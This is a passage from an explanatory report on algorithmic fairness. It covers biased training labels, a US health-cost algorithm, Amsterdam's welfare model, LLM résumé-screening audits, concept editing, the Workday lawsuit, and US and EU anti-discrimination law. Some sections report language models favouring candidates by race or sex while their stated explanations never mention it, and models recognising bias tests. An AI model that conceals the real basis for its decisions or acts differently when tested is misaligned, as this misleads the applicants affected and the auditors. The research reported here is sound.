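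Reweighing can correct for missing people or wrong labels, but not always for both at once. Suppose 60 of 240 people in a group are qualified, but two-thirds of the unqualified people are missing from the records and half of the qualified people are labeled unqualified. In the records, 30 of 120 people are then labeled qualified, which is a quarter, the same as the true rate. If the other group's recorded rate is also a quarter, reweighing changes nothing, so it doesn't correct for the missing people or the wrong labels.

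Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data, equal base rates, and a best classifier that is equally accurate for both groups. They also assume that bias affects qualified people at random. An employer who mostly overlooked women from one occupation would break that assumption, since the qualified women left in the records would not represent the others. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to arbitrary data and to more kinds of classifier. The extension still requires that the most accurate classifier on unbiased data already be fair, which no one can confirm from biased records.

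## 2019 to 2026: evidence from systems in use

Blum and Stangl could prove when a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier because they specified how the labels were wrong. Organisations that run systems seldom know how their own labels are wrong, and outsiders can seldom check because most developers keep their models secret. But since 2019, researchers have examined the workings of a widely used US health-care algorithm, and journalists have examined a welfare model that Amsterdam tried to make fair. Language models that screen job applicants are newer, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from experiments with altered or invented résumés.

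### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many US health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places in these programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to choose candidates. By industry estimates, they apply these tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital.

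The algorithm used patients' age, sex and one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict their costs the following year. It did not use race. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

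The score predicted cost almost equally accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care later cost $5,147 a year and white patients' care cost $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less than white patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work commitments, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

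This algorithm could easily have passed the usual fairness tests. It was well calibrated for cost, and it satisfied the four-fifths rule because it selected Black patients at about 1.6 times the rate for white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically. Enforcing demographic parity would have taken places away from Black patients, who were already sicker than the white patients selected with the same scores.

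Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
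| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions instead of predicted total costs nearly doubled the share of those selected who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for less of the total spending, but for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

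A more widely quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. None of the trained models came close to 46.5%, so the figure is better read as a measure of the disparity than as the likely result of training on a new label.

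Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score level would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

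Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a patient must see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits than white patients, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so their records may have missed more illnesses, which would make the true disparity larger than the measured one. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost a reasonable choice for a health system that wants only to save money, but they add that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and mainly prevent medical emergencies.

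*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered only one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication largely answers this objection for its own product, but not for other companies' tools. The 2019 paper reports only a plan to build the new label into a later version, so it does not show that patients benefited.

Checks on such tools remain patchy. In 2020 the US Congress requested a review of algorithms that use race or ethnicity in health care, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* notes that developers have checklists but no agreed quantitative method for routinely testing models in use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tried one candidate, a measure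 called AEquity, on the choice between these three labels. AEquity could identify the label that produced the least bias with only 1,024 patients. An analyst can use it only if the alternative labels are on record, as they were at this hospital.

### Reweighing in Amsterdam

In 2021, Amsterdam began a project to build Smart Check, a model that would select welfare applications for closer investigation. The aim was to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of those investigated. Biased algorithms had already harmed innocent people elsewhere in the Dutch welfare system, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) describes the project as an attempt to show that a city could use such a model ethically. Amsterdam changed the weights of the training records rather than the label.

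Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed account. The city gave the journalists its code and documents, ran their tests on its own data, and returned totals for each group. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists could not check the totals. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

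Smart Check gave each application a score based on 15 features and flagged those above 0.56. The features did not include sex, nationality or ethnic background. The labels were caseworkers' past judgements about which applications deserved investigation, and the city admitted that these judgements were open to interpretation. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes, but a flag did not mean rejection.

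The first version produced these results:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and Dutch applicants by the last. As in the COMPAS dispute, the measures conflict because the groups' recorded base rates differ. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones were labelled as needing investigation.

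The city decided to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and had experts re-examine the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had a different bias, wrongly investigating women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants apparently less often than Dutch ones.

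The city then reweighed the training records by nationality, giving more weight to Western applicants labelled as needing investigation and to non-Western applicants labelled as not needing it. This removed most of the nationality gap in wrongful flags. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the existing disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the reweighing did not account for. The city's entry in the Dutch government's algorithm register still listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach.

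People close to the project disagreed about it. *L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA* (Braun, Geiger and Guo, 2025), the French version of a magazine investigation, reports that Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, thought using the model on real people had fundamental problems that nobody could fix. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, saw a chance to make the system more efficient and less biased.

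From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened every new application, this time with real consequences. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed. Because the model was neither fairer nor more efficient, the city announced in late November that it would shelve the system.

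The extra investigations probably arose because more than half of the training records carried a positive label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of applications. For example, a model might flag half of the applications that need investigation and a quarter of those that do not. A third of its flags would be wrong if half of all applications needed investigation, but 87% would be wrong if only 7% did. Lighthouse Reports suggests that a higher cut-off could have fixed this, but found the reversed nationality gap harder to explain.

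The pilot is weak evidence against reweighing itself. The same correction gave nearly equal results on earlier data and a reversed gap in the pilot, so something other than the weights must have changed. The applicants may have differed, or investigators may have judged them differently, and chance may have contributed. The disadvantage for women is also little evidence about reweighing, because the city never corrected for sex. But the pilot shows that a gap closed on past records can reopen among new applicants, which is a serious problem for any method that an organisation applies once before launch. The labels were also a weakness, because they came from the caseworkers whose bias the city hoped to avoid.

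### What a résumé reveals

Amsterdam could choose its 15 features, but a language model receives the whole application. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. If an employer gives it a résumé and asks whether to interview the person, any phrase in the text can act as a proxy. A name suggests sex and ethnicity, and a college, a club or a way of writing may do the same. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models made covertly racist decisions based on dialect alone.

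Employers often delete names from résumés, but this leaves most of the other clues to an applicant's background. For *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each. The versions had no names, listed the same language skills, and differed only in a final section on interests and community work. This section hinted at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background, or at none. Models identified the intended background 76% of the time. They were always right when the clues were obvious, but with the subtlest clues the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

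Yet the same clues hardly affected hiring scores. Any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. In the formula for the surviving penalty, β × R², these models had a high R² but a β close to zero. A model can therefore infer a person's background after names are deleted without necessarily using it in the score.

### Hiring prompts with realistic details

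Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that whether a model discriminates can depend on what an employer includes in the prompt besides the résumé. Marks works at Anthropic, which makes some of the models they tested. They took real résumés from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, one of which explicitly prohibited both discriminating against disadvantaged groups and favouring them.

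With a simple prompt, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by 6 to 9 percentage points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Mistral Small, a smaller model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap was about 12 points averaged over the four instructions, and 15 for a single instruction.

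Whenever a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps were about the same size after the researchers removed the language about diversity, a possible cause, from Meta's description. A description of Palantir, a data-analysis company, produced gaps in the same direction.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking for a short explanation before the decision eliminated the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and none of the explanations mentioned either. The model accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams on the ground that her military experience was transferable, and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, citing that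 experience as one reason.

Karvonen and Marks tested a proxy other than names by removing the names and adding one line about membership of a college alumni network. Models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over graduates of Georgetown and Emory. A college also indicates prestige and region, so this result alone does not prove the models were responding to race.

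### Editing the model instead of the prompt

The researchers then tried to remove race and sex from the model's calculations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some concepts correspond to a direction in these numbers, so an activation lies further along that direction when the concept is present. The method, called affine concept editing, has four steps:

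1. Run the model on texts that are alike except for the race or sex they indicate, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction that separates the groups. Rescale the result to get a direction u of length one.
3. Calculate m, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Whenever the model processes a new text, move every activation to m along this direction and leave the rest of it unchanged.

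For an activation v, the edited version is

v − (v·u − m) × u

where v·u is the position of v along u. If the averages for two groups are 4 and 2, then m is 3, and an activation at 4.5 moves to 3. Feldman and colleagues' repair also moved groups to a midpoint, but it needed to know each applicant's group. This edit treats every applicant alike, so the employer needs group labels only for the texts that reveal the direction.

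Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short invented scenarios and tested the edit on the real résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. It also greatly reduced the gaps between colleges, although the directions came from texts that indicated race in other ways. This is the best evidence that the models had been using the colleges as proxies for race.

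The edit lowered accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by less than half a point in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two versions of Gemma-3. With the realistic prompts, it also raised the share of candidates the smaller Gemma-3 accepted from 53.5% to 67%. Closing a 12-point gap between two groups of equal size should move the average by no more than six points if both groups end up between their old rates. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient as well as less biased.

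The edit requires access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers did not test it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. They compared only Black candidates with white candidates, and men with women. They did not measure whether the edited models chose better employees.

### Newer models and conflicting audits

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job openings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their names were typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. Field experiments had found that human employers also favoured white names. The 13 later models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. Most also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

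Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overshot and then became more accurate. This is plausible, but their panel contains only one model from 2023, too few to establish a trend. Other audits have also found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* lists one that found hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, and another that found Black women received the least advantageous advice.

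The most careful test of current models found no clear bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They planned 36 comparisons between groups in advance, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the shares of Black and white candidates shortlisted differed by about 0.2 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce.

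Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the design of an audit can determine its result. When the models compared identical applications under different names, they always ranked them equally and usually identified the request as a test of bias. The researchers therefore disguised some tests by mixing applications of different quality. The models rarely described these as bias tests, and there was still no clear racial gap. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race did, or more.

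When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two résumés, the ratio of selection rates was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, but the models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine called at least 94% of pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different prompts. Karvonen and Marks also found almost no bias when they used simple prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Gao and colleagues gave only the firm, job title, location and date. Neither study included the descriptions of company culture or the strict limits on interviews that had produced the largest gaps. But developers have since replaced the models that showed those gaps, so only a test of current models with realistic prompts could settle whether the problem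 remains.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared general language models with one built for hiring and concluded that a good model can be both fairer and more accurate. This is consistent with the trade-off that Kamiran and Calders proved for a single classifier, since a different model may predict better.

### Mobley v. Workday

Audits with altered résumés show how a general model responds to a prompt, but they do not show how a commercial hiring product treats applicants. The best-known dispute about such a product is *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court case in California. As of early December 2026, the court had not decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

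Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him, which he blames on Workday's screening tools. Workday replied that it only sells software and is not an employer. A 2024 ruling, summarised in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action so that other applicants could join (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*).

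The court made several more rulings in 2026, but none decided whether the allegations are true. In June, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed and dismissed others, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed one applicant's claim that the software had discriminated against her because of asthma and past cancer, according to HR Dive. The applicant's complaint links the rejections to patterns of medical leave and treatment, which would be proxies for disability if the allegation is correct.

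The case may reveal less about the software than researchers would like, because a ruling held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data and the company need not hand them over (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked the court to break up this group and to reject broader classes based on race, sex, age and disability. The company describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It also argues that the disputed features came from two different companies, that each customer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the group. The hearing is scheduled for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

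## The law on proxies and protected data, 2011 to 2026

Whether a developer may use the methods described so far depends on two legal questions. The first is whether a model breaks the law if it burdens a protected group through a proxy without anyone intending it. The second is whether the developer may collect people's race or sex and use that data to correct the model. In 2026 US regulators reversed their position on the first question for consumer credit. European Union law addresses the second more directly than US law does.

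### The three-stage test

US courts built a test for unintended discrimination on *Griggs*, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. It has three stages:

1. The people suing identify a practice and show that it falls more heavily on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The people suing can still win by showing that a different practice would meet the need with less effect on the group.

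Lenders long faced the same test under Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), an article by the advocacy group National Consumer Law Center, reproduces the old wording. A practice with a disproportionate effect had to meet a business need that less disparate means could not achieve "as well".

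The third stage matters most for machine learning, because a developer can train many models on the same records. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 40% of women and predicts repayment correctly for 85% of borrowers. If another model is correct for 84.9% and approves 56% of men and 50% of women, the lender has little reason to keep the original. The lender has a much better defence if the alternative is correct for only 80%. The wording does not settle the cases in between. Preferential sampling removed most of the gap in the Census Income data but lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points, and a court would have to decide whether such a model still did the job "as well".

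In 2015 the Supreme Court extended this kind of liability to housing, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. A Texas agency had approved tax credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. A Dallas non-profit argued that this kept the city segregated. The justices held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers unintended effects. They added that a statistical gap is not enough, and that plaintiffs must show the defendant's policy caused it.

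The justices also said that another discrimination law covers unintended effects if its wording deals with what a practice leads to, as well as with what the person responsible had in mind, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. Both sides of the dispute over credit now rely on this passage.

### The 2026 credit rule

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot change a statute, but agencies can change their own rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its rules under the credit law a year later. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, states that the law has no effects test.

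Under the new wording, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. A lender would still break the law by refusing applicants from postcode 10451 in order to avoid Black borrowers. If its algorithm learned the same rule from past refusals, the lender would break the law only if someone could prove intent, even though the rule would refuse at least 93.75% of the Black applicants who live there.

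The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, took the same position in June. In *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), the office adds that a lender discriminates intentionally if it picks a neutral trait because it believes the trait will correlate with a protected one. An employer who targets workers with a particular pension status, assuming they are older, also discriminates intentionally.

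The law is less clear when a developer learns from an audit that a feature reveals race but keeps it because it predicts repayment. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. That case concerned the Constitution and a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. If courts read the credit rule the same way, a lender could knowingly keep a proxy, provided it did so for accuracy and not for the racial effect.

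### The argument over the text

The credit law makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB points out that the law lacks phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" or "otherwise make unavailable", which appear in the statutes that the Supreme Court has read to cover discriminatory effects. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that discriminating against someone on the basis of a trait ordinarily means knowing about the trait and acting because of it.

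The rule's opponents point out in National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs*, three years before Congress passed the credit law. A Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and it named *Griggs* as a guide. In 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The CFPB replies that regulators had relied only on this kind of legislative history since 1977, and that a committee report cannot override the law's text.

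*Inclusive Communities* also poses a problem for the CFPB. The justices held that section 805 of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, reaches unintended effects, even though its wording is close to the credit law's and has no phrase about consequences. The CFPB answers that section 805 exempts property appraisers, which would be pointless if the section covered only intent, and that the credit law has no such exemption. The distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB itself describes the justices' explanation as limited, so it is hard to know how much weight they gave the exemption.

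Earlier rulings do little to settle whether the credit law covers unintended effects. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, but according to the CFPB neither analysed the text. Two others assumed so without deciding, and one of these noted that the law has no language about effects. In 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the older reading was reasonable, and courts then accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to find the best reading themselves, so they need not accept the CFPB's new reading either.

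### Can a lender correct its model?

The CFPB fears that the old test pushed lenders to balance outcomes by race, discouraged policies that would have widened access to credit, and burdened the developers of AI models. The National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from five decades of enforcement. The Alliance also argues that removing an unnecessary barrier helps borrowers of every group, since lending to one creditworthy person does not require refusing another.

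Both sides describe something real. A lender can stop undervaluing non-taxable income, one of the changes the opponents cite, without turning anyone else away. Massaging, by contrast, changes one man's label from accepted to refused for every woman whose label it changes to accepted.

The word "advantaging" in the new rule could create legal problems for corrections of this kind. In the simulation by Lipton and colleagues, a classifier trained to hire more women gave extra credit for long hair. A critic could say that the developer had designed a neutral feature to work as a proxy in order to help a protected group. The developer could reply that the aim was to remove bias from the records, but the rule has no explicit exception for that. According to the complaint, banking and business groups warned that lenders would stop looking for disparities, for fear that the CFPB would treat any correction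 as intentional discrimination. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Two lawsuits and other agencies

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued over the rule in Washington on 27 May 2026, with the non-profit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders find and reduce disparities in their models. The companies say they have already lost work because of the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority there may well agree with the CFPB.

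The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). A separate case could have settled the question sooner. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) reports in *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* that it urged a federal appeals court to hold that the credit law does not cover disparate impact. The court ruled for the defendants on 4 August, but the Chamber says only that the decision upheld the trial judge's handling of the claim.

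Three days later the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces the credit law, announced that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind. It will still pursue intentional discrimination, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, the commissioners argue that almost every policy affects groups differently, so regulators can choose whom to accuse. That fairly describes the test's first stage. The other two stages are meant to limit that choice, although the commissioners think the business-need defence gives little protection in practice.

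Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, an opponent's account, describes another FTC proposal as pressing AI companies not to correct algorithmic bias.

### Where unintended effects still count

The Fair Housing Act still covers unintended effects in mortgages, home equity loans and home repair loans. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but NCLC points out that claims under the Act do not depend on that regulation. A mortgage lender whose model learned to avoid ZIP code 10451 could therefore still have to justify doing so, while a credit card company with the same model would not have to under the new federal rule.

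State law may fill part of this gap. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. In May 2026, Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, so a characteristic can be a proxy even if the employer didn't intend to use it as one.

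In employment, the three-stage test remains in the federal statute, and people can still sue under it. But the Office of Legal Counsel argued on 9 June 2026 that liability under the test can coerce employers into discriminating and raises constitutional problems. If courts accepted that argument, it would affect areas of law well beyond credit.

Because the rules differ between states, a lender that works in many of them has a reason to keep testing its models. One commenter told the CFPB that banks would hardly change their compliance programmes. The two consultancies say they have lost business, which suggests otherwise, although they have an interest in saying so.

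### Testing for race without a record of race

To test a model for disparities, a lender needs to know or estimate who belongs to each group. Regulation B requires mortgage lenders to ask applicants about race and sex. It generally forbids other lenders from asking, with an exception for those that test themselves. The 2026 rule did not change these limits.

Lenders and regulators therefore often estimate race from a person's surname and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black, that 80% of a neighbourhood's residents are Black, and that 20% of the whole population is. For each group, the method multiplies the group's share of the surname by its share of the neighbourhood, then divides by its share of the population:

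- Black: 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 2
- everyone else: 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.125

The estimated probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 2/2.125, or 94%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

The FTC calls methods of estimating race "dodgy" and cites criticism of their error rates for minorities. The criticism has some basis, since researchers who estimated applicants' race in mortgage data tended to overestimate disparities. But a lender that is not allowed to ask about race usually cannot test for disparities without such estimates.

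### Sex in European insurance prices

EU law prohibits indirect discrimination even when it is unintentional, though the protected characteristics differ between fields such as employment and insurance. But the best-known European ruling on prediction concerns the direct use of a protected attribute.

In 2004 the EU banned insurers from using sex to set prices, but let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Test-Achats, a Belgian consumer association, challenged the exception. On 1 March 2011 the EU Court of Justice struck it down because it had no time limit and could have postponed equal treatment indefinitely. From 21 December 2012, when the ruling took effect, an insurer could no longer charge a man more because men on average have more accidents, even if it had accurate data to show this.

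The ruling did not ban features that correlate with sex. In its December 2011 guidelines, the European Commission said that insurers could still price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, as long as engine size is a risk factor in its own right. The earlier formula for a surviving penalty shows why this condition matters. Suppose that men cost an insurer €100 a year more than women who match them on every other feature, and that those features explain 30% of the variation in sex. A linear model trained without sex would still charge men an average of €30 more than women for this difference, because it would put too much weight on features that correlate with sex.

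An insurer could avoid this by training the model with sex included and then assigning everyone the same sex, as Žliobaitė recommends for salaries. The guidelines let insurers keep recording customers' sex for purposes such as monitoring their overall mix of risks, so *Test-Achats* does not require them to work without the data.

### Sensitive data under the AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, with a list of exceptions. Sex and age are not in this special category. A developer can therefore often check a model for bias against women but not against an ethnic minority.

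The EU's AI Act of 2024 added a narrow permission for developers of high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. They may process the special categories where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The main conditions are that

- other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not do the job
- the developer restricts and documents access, and limits any reuse
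- nobody outside the organisation receives the data
- the developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

Some of these conditions make auditing harder. A developer cannot simply send the records to an outside researcher. It must also delete them after correcting the bias, even though the correction may not last. In Amsterdam, reweighing nearly closed a gap on past applications, but the gap reversed among new ones. A developer that had deleted its data on ethnicity would have to collect it again to notice such a change.

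The 2026 amendments began with a European Commission proposal in November 2025. It would extend the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, subject to safeguards. It would also replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The wider permission would matter most to organisations that buy a model and want to test it on their own customers. Neither version lets a developer treat people differently by ethnic group when the system makes decisions.

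### Which methods the rules leave open

The legal risk of a correction depends largely on when it uses the protected attribute, S:

| Method | S in training | S at prediction | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cut-offs, reject option, two-model naive Bayes, feature repair | Yes | Yes | Treats people differently because of S |
| Massaging, reweighing, leaf relabelling, reductions approach | Yes | Not required | Needs lawful access to S; the US rule on intentional proxies may apply |
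| Choosing a better label, as in the health-care study | No | No | Still needs S to check the result |
| Deleting S and doing nothing else | No | No | Proxy effects remain, and may be unlawful where intent is not required |

The correction that performed best in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, a separate cut-off for each group, is therefore the hardest to defend in court. US lenders could lawfully use S openly only in special programmes for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Since July 2026, for-profit lenders may no longer base such programmes on race, colour, national origin or sex.

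Corrections that use S only in training fit European law better, because the AI Act provides for them in high-risk systems. In US lending, the safest approach is probably to train several models without S and, among those that predict about equally well, choose the one with the smallest disparity. The lender still needs S, or an estimate of it, to compare the disparities, and could still face a claim of intentional discrimination for choosing a model based on its racial effect.

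Nobody can measure the acceptance-rate gap a method leaves, or test it for equalized odds, without some information about who belongs to which group. An auditor who lacks this information can submit matched applications under different names, as Collier did at St George's, but this shows only how the system responds to the names. With census figures, an auditor can also use the redlining theorem to calculate a lower bound on a group's refusal rate, but the bound is often uninformative when refusals are rare.
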